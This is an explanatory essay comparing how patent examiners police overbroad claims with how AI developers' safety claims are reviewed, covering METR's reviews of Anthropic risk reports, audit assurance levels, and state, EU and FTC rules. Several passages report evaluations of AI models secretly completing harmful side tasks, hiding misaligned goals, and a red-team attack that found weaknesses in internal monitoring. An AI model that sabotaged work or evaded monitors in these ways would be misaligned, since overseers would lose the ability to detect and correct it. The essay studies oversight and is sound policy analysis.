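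The average may have fallen partly because the test became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. The index also covers matters such as training data and economic impact, so a low score does not show that a company's safety claims lack support. One finding that does bear directly on those claims, reported by Vishwarupe and colleagues, is that no major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model trained on the questions may have memorized the answers.

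A narrower comparison uses STREAM, a checklist of what a developer should report about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully met each of eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met each of another eight. No report met any of the remaining seven. Individual tests did worse, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report at least partly met only five of the 19 criteria that applied to it.

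Missing details can change what a result means. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. In the o3 report, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that required picking one correct answer. On the version that the test's makers recommend, which requires finding all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that did not appear on the easier version.

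STREAM came out after the three developers' reports, so they could not have followed it, and they were among the most open companies at the time. The comparison is therefore no evidence about reports from late 2026, but it shows what even careful developers left out. One of the criteria that no report met was to state concretely which results would have led the company to a different conclusion.

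Stein-Perlman made the same complaint in June 2025, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three biology tests and did well on a fourth, but the company did not explain why it still considered the model below its danger threshold, or what score would have led it to conclude otherwise. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it described one set of biology tests as too easy to rule out danger. It later reported that Claude 4 was below the threshold on those tests, without mentioning its earlier assessment.

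The problem persisted in 2026, when METR criticised the Opus 4.6 sabotage report for making few predictions that a test could prove wrong, such as which long tasks the model would fail. The timing of such predictions matters as much as their content, because a developer that sets the passing score after seeing the results can always set it where the model passes. If Anthropic had announced before its staff survey how many worrying answers would rule out a "very low" rating, and whether a follow-up conversation could replace a first answer, readers could have checked the rating against that rule.

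## How patent examiners police overclaiming

Applicants write their own patent claims and have good reason to make them broad. Chiang argues in *Forcing Patent Claims* that this self-interest is a bigger problem than ambiguous wording. AI developers also write their own safety claims, but a patent applicant needs an examiner to approve each claim.

The inventor of the underwater glue can show how this works. Suppose she has made her glue from lime and the resin of pine, spruce or larch. She states in the specification that other plant resins will work too, and files three claims:

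1. A glue that sets under water, containing lime and a plant resin.
2. The glue of claim 1, in which the resin comes from a conifer.
3. The glue of claim 2, in which the resin is pine resin.

Claim 1 is an independent claim, which stands alone. Claims 2 and 3 are dependent claims. Each includes everything in the claim it refers to and adds a condition, so it covers less than that claim.

### Reading the claim broadly

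The examiner first has to decide what "plant resin" covers. The USPTO's *Claim Interpretation; Broadest Reasonable Interpretation* requires him to give the words the broadest meaning that a skilled reader of the specification would find reasonable. Frankincense and myrrh are plant resins in ordinary usage, so claim 1 covers them, even if the inventor was thinking only of conifers. Although all her examples use conifers, the examiner may not save the claim by reading "plant resin" as "conifer resin".

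This is fair because the applicant can still change the words, for example by writing "conifers" if she means conifers. If the examiner read the claim as narrower than its wording but left the wording unchanged, the applicant might later use it against somebody who makes glue from myrrh. Courts read a granted patent differently, partly because they can consult the full record of exchanges between the applicant and the examiner.

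An examiner's reading of a claim must be reasonable as well as broad. In *In re Cortright* (1999), an applicant claimed a method to "restore hair growth", and the USPTO's appeal board took this to mean returning the hair to its original state. The Federal Circuit disagreed because the specification and three similar patents used the phrase for any increase in growth. Applicants can avoid such disputes by clearly defining their terms in the specification.

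A reviewer who applied the patent rule to Google DeepMind's unclear phrase "internal deployment" would take it to mean deployment across all of Google and ask for evidence covering that. If DeepMind meant something narrower, it would be up to DeepMind to narrow the phrase.

### Why the examiner must give reasons first

The examiner then compares the claim with the specification. In *In re Marzocchi* (1971), an appeals court held that the USPTO must accept the statements in a specification as accurate unless it can explain why it doubts them and support that doubt with evidence or sound argument. Until the office does so, the court observed, applicants don't need to go to the expense of supporting a "presumptively accurate disclosure".

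The USPTO requires examiners to give specific technical reasons for rejecting a claim as too broad, though they don't always have to cite a publication. They may not rely on personal opinion, or reject a broad claim only because the specification has a single working example. They must explain why a skilled reader could not extend that example to everything the claim covers. This is easier in chemistry, because *Marzocchi* accepted that the unpredictability of chemical reactions can sometimes be reason enough for doubt.

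Sometimes an inventor's own description of the invention is evidence that a claim is too broad. In *AK Steel v. Sollac* (2003), the patent claimed an aluminium coating with up to 10% silicon, but the inventor had warned in the specification that more than 0.5% caused problems. The Federal Circuit treated the warning as evidence that the higher amounts would not work. A reviewer can similarly use the limitations section of an AI safety report as evidence that its claims are too broad.

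The presumption also helps applicants who rely on indirect tests. An inventor who claims a treatment for patients may have tested it only on cells or animals. If researchers in the field accept that such a test predicts the effect in patients, even inexactly, the examiner must accept it too, unless he has evidence that it does not.

A safety case starts from the opposite presumption, that the system is unsafe. AI developers would also struggle to benefit from the patent rule on indirect tests, because it depends on a field agreeing which tests predict real results. Bean and colleagues found that many AI benchmarks come without evidence of validity.

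### A rejection and a reply

Suppose the examiner finds a textbook which explains that frankincense and myrrh contain a gum that dissolves in water. The inventor's own specification attributes the hardening to a reaction between lime and certain acids, which are plentiful in conifer resin. He therefore has a reason to doubt that every plant resin will work. The USPTO's manual chapter on rejections under section 112(a) provides standard wording for a claim that is only partly supported, and he adapts it:

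*The specification, while being enabling for glues made with lime and conifer resin, does not reasonably provide enablement for glues made with lime and any other plant resin. Some of these resins contain gum that dissolves in water. The specification gives no way to tell which of them will set, or how to adapt the mixture to them.*

In a real rejection, the examiner would explain the *Wands* factors in more detail, but even this short one shows the inventor what she has supported as well as what she has not. The USPTO uses a different form when the examiner thinks nothing in the claim is enabled, and it asks examiners to point out acceptable subject matter as early as they can.

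The inventor must now respond. She can argue that any glue-maker would know to avoid gummy resins, but once the examiner has raised a reasonable doubt, her lawyer's arguments cannot replace evidence. She can submit new tests, which must show that the specification more likely than not enables the claim. Success with one more resin would not be enough, because her evidence must match the breadth of the claim.

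An applicant can also submit an expert's statement, but the expert must give facts. In *In re Brandstadter* (1973), the application described a computer for forwarding messages mostly as a diagram of labelled boxes. Several experts stated that a skilled person could program it, but they did not say how many programmers or hours this would take, and the court was not persuaded. In *In re Brown* (1973), an expert had written the necessary program, but only after several meetings with the inventor, so his success did not show that the application alone was enough.

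Her third option is to narrow the claim. Marco, Sarnoff and deGrazia (2016), in *Patent Claims and Patent Scope*, describe a common way of doing this, called "rolling up", in which the applicant moves the condition from a dependent claim into the independent one. Here, the inventor moves the condition from claim 2 into claim 1, which becomes:

*A glue that sets under water, containing lime and resin from a conifer.*

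The examiner accepts this, although the inventor has tried only three of the hundreds of conifer species, because the acids give a reason to expect the others to work. In *In re Goffe* (1976), a court warned against limiting the first inventor to what he "has found will work", because claims must protect inventors well enough to encourage them. An examiner looks for the widest claim the specification supports, which may be much wider than the list of examples.

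### After the examiner's decision

An applicant who will not narrow her claim can appeal to the USPTO's Patent Trial and Appeal Board and then to the Federal Circuit. The USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024) describe a case that reached the Federal Circuit, *In re Starrett* (2023), in which the applicant claimed a computer storage medium for "augmented telepathic data". The claim contained 47 "or" clauses and potentially covered more than 140 trillion versions. The examiner rejected it because the specification did not explain how the claimed elements worked, and both the board and the court agreed.

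For nine months after the USPTO grants a patent, anyone except the owner can ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board for a post-grant review. In *Medytox v. Galderma* (2023), which began this way, the owner proposed a new claim to a botulinum toxin treatment that produced a response in 50% or more of patients. The court interpreted this as a range from 50% to 100%. The claim failed because the specification had at most three examples above 50%, and the board found that a skilled reader could not achieve a response rate above 62% without undue experimentation.

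*Medytox* also shows why patent rules cannot be applied unchanged to safety claims. The factual statement "at least 50% of patients respond" is true if 62% respond, but a patent claim in the same words covers every treatment with a response rate from 50% to 100%, including those that nobody yet knows how to make. A developer that reports that a filter blocks at least 95% of dangerous requests is making a factual statement, so it does not have to show how to block all of them.

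Once a patent is nine months old, the usual way to challenge it for lack of enablement is in court, where a company accused of infringement can argue that the claim is invalid, as Sanofi did against Amgen. The company needs "clear and convincing" evidence, whereas an examiner only has to find that the claim more likely than not lacks support. An overclaim is therefore harder to remove once the examiner has missed it.

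### Why applicants file a ladder of claims

Courts judge each claim separately. Suppose the inventor gets her patent on conifer resins, and a rival later proves that resin from most conifers other than pine makes useless glue, which nobody could have predicted from the specification. The claim to conifer resins may be invalid, but the claim to pine resin can still be valid. If the rival is selling a pine glue, it still infringes the pine claim.

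A developer could write its safety claims in the same way. For a medical chatbot, the narrowest claim might cover adults asking in English, the next might cover adults asking in any language, and the widest might cover all users. Each claim would need its own evidence. If somebody found a dangerous flaw in the chatbot's answers to children, readers would know that the widest claim had failed and that the two narrower ones still had support.

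US courts sometimes let a patent owner stop a product that falls just outside the words of a claim but works in substantially the same way. Under a rule called prosecution history estoppel, an owner who narrowed the claim to get the patent usually loses this extra protection for whatever she gave up. The glue inventor changed "plant resin" to "conifer", so she could not normally stop a rival who used the resin of the mastic tree, which is not a conifer. The rule prevents applicants from describing a claim as narrow to the examiner and as broad to a court. It has exceptions, for instance when nobody could have foreseen the substitute at the time of the amendment.

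A patent owner who discovers that she claimed too much by mistake can ask for a reissue to correct the error before a rival attacks it. She surrenders the patent, and the USPTO examines the corrected claims and may grant a replacement for the rest of the original term. She cannot add new matter. She can ask for narrower claims at any time during the patent's life, but she must apply for broader ones within two years of the grant and cannot use the broader claims to recover what she gave up to get the patent.

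### How much examination changes claims

Marco and colleagues studied how examination changes claims by comparing the published application with the final patent for 2.1 million US patents. They counted the words in the shortest independent claim of each. A longer version of the same claim is generally narrower, because each added condition usually excludes something. For example, "glue" covers more than "glue containing conifer resin". The main exception is a list of alternatives, where adding an alternative makes the claim both longer and broader.

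In applications that became patents, the shortest independent claim averaged 111 words at filing, and examination added about 45. Its length did not change in about a quarter of cases. The number of independent claims fell by 0.4 on average. Abandoned applications started with shorter claims, averaging 94 words, which fits the idea that broad claims are harder to patent.

The pattern depends on the field. In biotechnology, examination removed 1.5 independent claims but added only 11 words, perhaps because a chemical name can define a substance in few words. Word counts alone would therefore understate how much biotechnology examiners do.

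The published version, *Patent claims and patent scope* (Marco, Sarnoff and deGrazia, 2019), also found more narrowing when examination was longer and more intense. This does not prove that extra time causes the narrowing, since broad applications take longer to examine and have more scope to cut.

IPWatchdog's *Pursuit of Extremely Short Patent Claims* (2016) found a similar pattern in a smaller comparison of two companies. Extremely short independent claims appeared in 13% and 9% of the companies' applications, but in 1% or fewer of the patents each received.

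These results show that examiners do more than approve claims as filed, but not that claims end up with the right scope. Applicants have a strong incentive to claim more at first than they expect to keep, so part of the narrowing only removes that excess. The data also do not show why a claim changed. An applicant may have added 45 words to avoid an earlier invention, and the claim may still cover far more than the specification teaches.

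### Time, money and repeated applications

A thorough reading of a patent application and its claims may take weeks, but examiners have less than 24 hours, according to an estimate in a law review article that Marco and colleagues quote. Specifications have also grown. Patently-O's *The Expanding Patent Document* (2026) analysed 7.6 million published applications and found that the average specification went from about 7,600 words in 2005 to more than 13,000 in early 2025, while the number of claims fell. A longer specification may support its claims better, but examiners have to read more to check whether it does.

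In 2017 the law professors Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman published a study that followed individual patent examiners through promotions, which reduce the time they get for each application. After a promotion, examiners searched less thoroughly and granted more patents. Because the study compares examiners with their own earlier work, differences between strict and lenient examiners do not explain the result. Growing experience is harder to rule out as an explanation.

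*Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* (Wilson-deGrazia, 2019) explains part of this pattern differently. Experienced examiners approve more applications at the first review, which earlier researchers took as a sign of lower quality. The thesis attributes most of the increase to learning and finds that it does not reduce quality, although examination quality still differed between junior and senior examiners. An experienced examiner may see at once which change would make a claim acceptable and suggest it instead of rejecting the claim.

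Money may also affect which patents are granted. In a 2013 study that Marco and colleagues summarise, Frakes and Wasserman found that the fee-funded USPTO was more likely to grant the types of patent that would bring in the most revenue. A rejected applicant can also pay for another round of examination or file a related application, so a rejection isn't always final. In 2015 Frakes and Wasserman tested whether an office short of resources grants more patents in the fields where applicants most often try again.

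In October 2025, the USPTO began a pilot in which an AI tool searches for earlier documents before an examiner takes up the application, and sends the applicant a list of the most relevant ones. This can warn applicants early that their inventions are not new. Examiners must still use their technical judgement to decide whether the specification supports everything in the claim, which the tool does not test.

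### Experiments that nobody has carried out

Examiners have no laboratories and do not repeat an inventor's experiments. Patents can also include prophetic examples, which describe results the inventor only predicts. US law allows them as long as the wording does not imply that the work was done. The law professor Janet Freilich estimated in 2019 that at least 17% of the examples in US chemistry and biology patents are prophetic. She has also argued that many of the experiments inventors did carry out would probably not give the same results if repeated.

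There is a case for allowing predictions. When Gordon Gould applied for a patent on a light amplifier, the basis of the laser, nobody had built one. In *Gould v. Quigg* (1987), the Federal Circuit held that the lack of a working device was not enough reason to reject the application. Requiring finished experiments would delay the publication of ideas like Gould's and favour inventors who could afford a laboratory.

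An examiner can question an example if its wording leaves unclear whether the experiment happened. The applicant should then supply a real result or strong reasons to expect the predicted one. But because of the presumption in *Marzocchi*, an examiner will normally believe a plausible result written in the past tense. The system therefore relies heavily on applicants' honesty, backed by the threat that a court will refuse to enforce the patent if the applicant deliberately deceived the USPTO.

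### What the system depends on

Examination works partly because the USPTO can reject claims. As Marco and colleagues point out, applicants have no incentive to narrow their claims unless an examiner rejects them. If examiners could only publish critical opinions, the glue inventor could ignore them and keep claiming "plant resin."

Policing overclaiming also requires a public record. Rivals can usually read the rejection, the reply and the amended claims, and use them to stop the patent owner from reclaiming scope she gave up. The record is less useful if the examiner does not explain how he understood the claim. In a pilot programme, the USPTO (2016) asked examiners to go beyond the legal minimum and write down their interpretation and reasoning.

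Finally, the system depends on rivals to catch what examiners miss. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that the USPTO is right to limit the time it spends on each application, because most patents never lead to a licence or a lawsuit. He called this "rational ignorance" and argued that society saves money by leaving the closest scrutiny to the few cases where a company has enough at stake to pay for it. Amgen's claims received that scrutiny because Sanofi had a competing drug to defend.

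Disputes tend to involve broader patents. Written Description (2017), a patent-law blog, summarises Marco and Miller's finding that patents with shorter independent claims, a sign of breadth, were more likely to be litigated. Their model's predictive power came mostly from features of the application as filed and less from the examination. But a company will seldom pay to challenge a patent that does not threaten its business, so an overbroad claim can last until the patent expires if it obstructs nobody who can afford to challenge it.

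## Who reviews AI safety claims, and with what powers

An AI developer can publish a safety claim without anyone's approval. Outside reviewers examine some claims closely, but they usually see only what the developer agrees to show them, and they can't force the developer to withdraw a claim. Regulators can impose penalties, but mostly after the claim is public.

### How METR grades a risk report

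METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing in AI to a patent examiner's action. METR's *Updates* lists five of them between October 2025 and November 2026. In its review of the 2025 pilot report, METR split Anthropic's argument into separate claims and asked three questions about each:

- **Adequacy of information:** does the report explain its evidence clearly, or could Anthropic easily clear up an ambiguity by sharing more?
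- **Analytical rigor:** does the reasoning support the claim, and does the report judge the strength of its own evidence correctly?
- **Agreement:** does METR believe that the claim has strong support, whether from the report or from other sources?

Reviewers can use evidence from outside the report to answer the third question, but a patent examiner considers only the application and what people in the field knew when the inventor filed it.

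METR also grades each of its objections by how much it matters to the report's main conclusion.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Minor issue | Very unlikely to change the key conclusion |
| Significant issue | Creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but METR does not think it affects the key conclusion |
| Critical issue | Likely to affect the key conclusion |

METR can find many significant issues in a report and still accept its conclusion. In its review of the February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR graded 15 claims and found significant issues with the reasoning behind eight of them. It found no critical issues and agreed with the overall conclusion. Anthropic's case rested on four general claims, and METR was uncertain about one of them, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

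A patent examiner can reject one claim and allow the next because each defines a separate right. The claims in a safety case support one another, so a reviewer who doubts one must also work out whether the conclusion still holds without it.

An earlier version of the pilot review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the published review listed nine minor and three significant. According to METR, some of those 12 were new, and Anthropic had also addressed objections that METR raised only in conversation or other messages. The net drop of 11 therefore understates how many issues the two sides resolved.

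### Checking what the report leaves out

METR also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that the company had to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in ways that would make its written reasoning look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider could not have found this error by reading the published argument.

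METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the completed checklist, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also arranged to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published the review. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the company's. The interview gives some protection against a deliberately false answer, but little against a mistake the employee shared or an error on a subject the employee knew nothing about.

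A developer's private answers can ease some of a reviewer's concerns and raise others. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a harmful side task while doing ordinary work. Anthropic later told METR privately that the experiment had flaws and that the model probably did worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

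METR, unlike a patent examiner, sometimes runs its own tests. In March 2026 it reported that one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October it described a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a Redwood Research employee, that also found new weaknesses. A reader can therefore learn more about the claim "our monitors would catch this" from a few person-weeks of attack than from a much longer study of the developer's wording.

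### Who pays METR, and who can stop it from publishing

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments. Its income comes mainly from donations, with a small part from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts substantial free use of the companies' models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need developers' fees to keep operating.

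METR depends on developers' cooperation. Of the 15 model evaluations it lists, it carried out 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen), and anyone can download the weights of those models. A reviewer can test a public model without permission, but it needs the developer's permission to read a private risk report or interview staff. A developer that disliked a review could refuse to take part in the next one.

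Anthropic's rights over METR's reviews have also changed from one review to the next.

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, an internal review, written and spoken answers | Review under a nondisclosure agreement |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report, an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and a general veto |
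| Misalignment section of the August report, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Redaction and a veto |
| Automated-research section of the August report, November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information |

In the March 2026 case, Anthropic could have stopped publication altogether. METR explained that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted to limit such rights to redactions in future. Anthropic's review led to only one change, a less revealing wording of one minor issue.

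The October review was still subject to a veto because its reviewers had begun work before Anthropic announced new terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review.

An unused veto can still affect what the public learns. If a developer blocked one review in five, each of the four published reviews would still carry a true statement that nobody had blocked it. Anthropic reduced this danger in early 2026 by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers could notice if the review never appeared. A reviewer may also soften a criticism to avoid a veto, and readers cannot detect this. METR reported that the pilot's publication process had not changed its conclusions or tone.

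In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. The new terms date from 15 October. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six members, works with company hardware in space that Anthropic provides, and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has no veto over publication of the team's risk analysis.

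### When the reviewer can't show its evidence

Better access created a new problem in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

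*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models.

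METR limited its claim to the kind of task it could measure and published the range. But readers have to take on trust part of its reasoning for preferring "twice" to "1.4 times". METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A patent examiner's reasons are normally public, so rivals can check them. When the evidence for an AI safety claim is secret, outsiders can rely only on the reviewer's judgement and reputation, so the reviewer's independence matters more.

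### Reviewing a safety case from outside

Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, had far less access. Their review took about four person-months. DeepMind clarified what it meant by its main claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end.

Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, looked for weaknesses in every step, and then criticised each other's work. They recorded the weaknesses as defeaters, which are reasons for doubt that would undermine the conclusion if left unanswered.

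This approach works well for finding flaws in an argument. The reviewers needed no secret information to show that DeepMind's wording covered more than its tests did. But they could not find out whether DeepMind had better evidence in its files, or whether it had relied on the case when it released the model. METR's discovery about Opus 4's training, by contrast, depended on Anthropic answering a follow-up question.

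Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers give reviewers a description of the system and its surroundings, the decision the safety case is meant to support, their own hazard analysis, and their reasons for expecting the case to remain valid for the stated time. Most of this would help even a reviewer who never saw a confidential document.

### Assurance levels

Reviewers can overclaim too. A team that has tried a model for three weeks through its ordinary interface has little basis for certifying the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tie the confidence of an auditor's conclusion to the auditor's access, time and methods.

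| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; use of several model versions and some private documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to the system, unredacted safety cases, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
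| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures loose and very uncertain estimates. In January 2026 they thought auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might manage AAL-2 by mid-year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

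The sample conclusions get stronger with each level. An AAL-1 auditor might report that it found no evidence, in a three-week test, that a system could reliably assist with new cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could say that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Only an AAL-3 auditor could say that the company had carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size, because it would have a continuous view of the company's computing.

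The 11-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters shows what the levels mean in practice. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value and would probably have missed the gap. An AAL-2 auditor compares policy with practice in the areas it samples, so it would have found the gap only if it had sampled the contractor platforms. An AAL-3 auditor could examine those platforms without Anthropic's agreement, but it would still have to think of looking there.

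METR's November assessment resembles AAL-2 more than AAL-1 in its length and its use of interviews and documents. But it focused on one question, and, as Lorica notes, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Calling it an AAL-2 audit of Anthropic would be an overclaim.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that when a company withholds something without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when they can't obtain the records they need. This would move the burden of proof to the company without a new law. It works only if the auditor can publish the inference and the company can't hire someone more agreeable. The proposal therefore includes standard contracts to prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and an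 official body to supervise the auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the company under audit would have to pay the auditor.

Three METR employees contributed to the proposal. Another METR employee, Ajeya Cotra, doubts that there is enough to audit yet. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or refute, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedure even if the procedure is useless.

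Patent examiners face less of this difficulty because every application must contain numbered claims. If AI developers had to write their claims in a similar form, auditors would have something definite to check. Cotra's second problem would remain, since even a clearly worded claim about loss of control is hard to check when nobody agrees on how to test it.

Outside review is still largely voluntary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which chose to take part. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have since pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

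### False statements under California and New York law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to use any.

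The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances.

Suppose a developer announces that its filters protect every use of a model, unaware that they are switched off on one platform. The case would depend on whether the developer had checked carefully enough for its false belief to be reasonable. A developer that had listed every route to the model and tested each one would have a much better defence than one that had assumed the filters were working.

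This law is harder to enforce against a claim that goes beyond its evidence but might be true. If a developer rates a risk "very low" based on a survey that can't show this, the Attorney General may be unable to prove the rating false. The state would then have to argue that the developer misled readers about the strength of its evidence. That argument would be harder to win if the developer had published the full survey, even if the survey didn't support the rating.

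The law's definition of catastrophic risk also limits its reach. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction or evading its developer's control. Other laws would have to cover a company that wrongly called a medical chatbot safe for children.

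The maximum penalty for one violation is about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. If a developer thought it had a 10% chance of paying the maximum, its expected penalty would be $100,000, much less than the cost of even an AAL-1 audit. The penalty alone gives a large company little financial reason to hire an auditor, although a lawsuit could also damage its reputation and sales.

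New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to remove this ban and bring the law closer to California's. The state's Attorney General will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for false statements. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days unless the incident poses an imminent danger to life. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

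### Model reports in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to things like public health and safety. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta refused.

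Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report on each model it brings to market. The report must justify the decision to proceed, including the safety margin, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months. The public may see only a summary.

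The code also specifies when a developer may rely on an assessment of another model. It must know the earlier model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer has found no materially different way for the new model to cause systemic harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the earlier one on suitable quick benchmarks of dangerous ability, apart from negligible differences or small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
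3. The developer knows of no other difference, for example in the model's design, tendencies, tools or safeguards, that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

A developer that meets these conditions can do without the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise expects.

This rule for extending a claim from a tested example to an untested one is much like the patent rules on claiming a class. The third condition serves the same purpose as the "general quality" in patent law, since it requires the two models to be alike in the ways that matter. The second condition is weaker when benchmarks become too easy. If the old and new models both score 99%, the scores can't show whether the new one is far more capable.

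Unlike the voluntary code, the AI Act is binding. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so it can intervene but doesn't run a system of examination.

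### The detector that was "98 percent" accurate

US consumer law applies to a much wider range of AI claims. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, announced a case against Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate and claimed to have developed it using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC's complaint, the tool's model had been trained or adjusted to classify only academic writing, and independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text.

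Workado's advertisement implied two mistakes in every 100 texts, but the tool was 53% accurate and made about 47. A coin toss would make about 50 on an equal mixture of human and AI writing. In the terms used for safety claims, Workado had extended its claim beyond the domain it had built the tool for.

Workado settled, and the FTC made its order final in August 2025. The company may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It also had to email customers about the order and must report on its compliance. It paid no fine, though breaking such an order can cost a company more than $50,000 per violation.

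The phrase about timing reflects an older rule. In a 1984 policy statement, the FTC said that an advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before publishing it. An unsupported claim can therefore break the law even if it later turns out to be true. If an advertisement says "tests prove" something, the advertiser must have those tests. If it doesn't claim a particular kind of evidence, the amount required depends on factors such as the type of product, the cost of obtaining evidence, what experts in the field would consider reasonable, and the consequences if the claim is false.

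The *Wands* factors do not include how much harm a non-working member of the class would do, but that harm matters a great deal for AI. A company that calls a spelling checker "reliable" and one that calls a medical chatbot "safe" would need very different amounts of evidence, even if both products had been tested on the same number of sentences.

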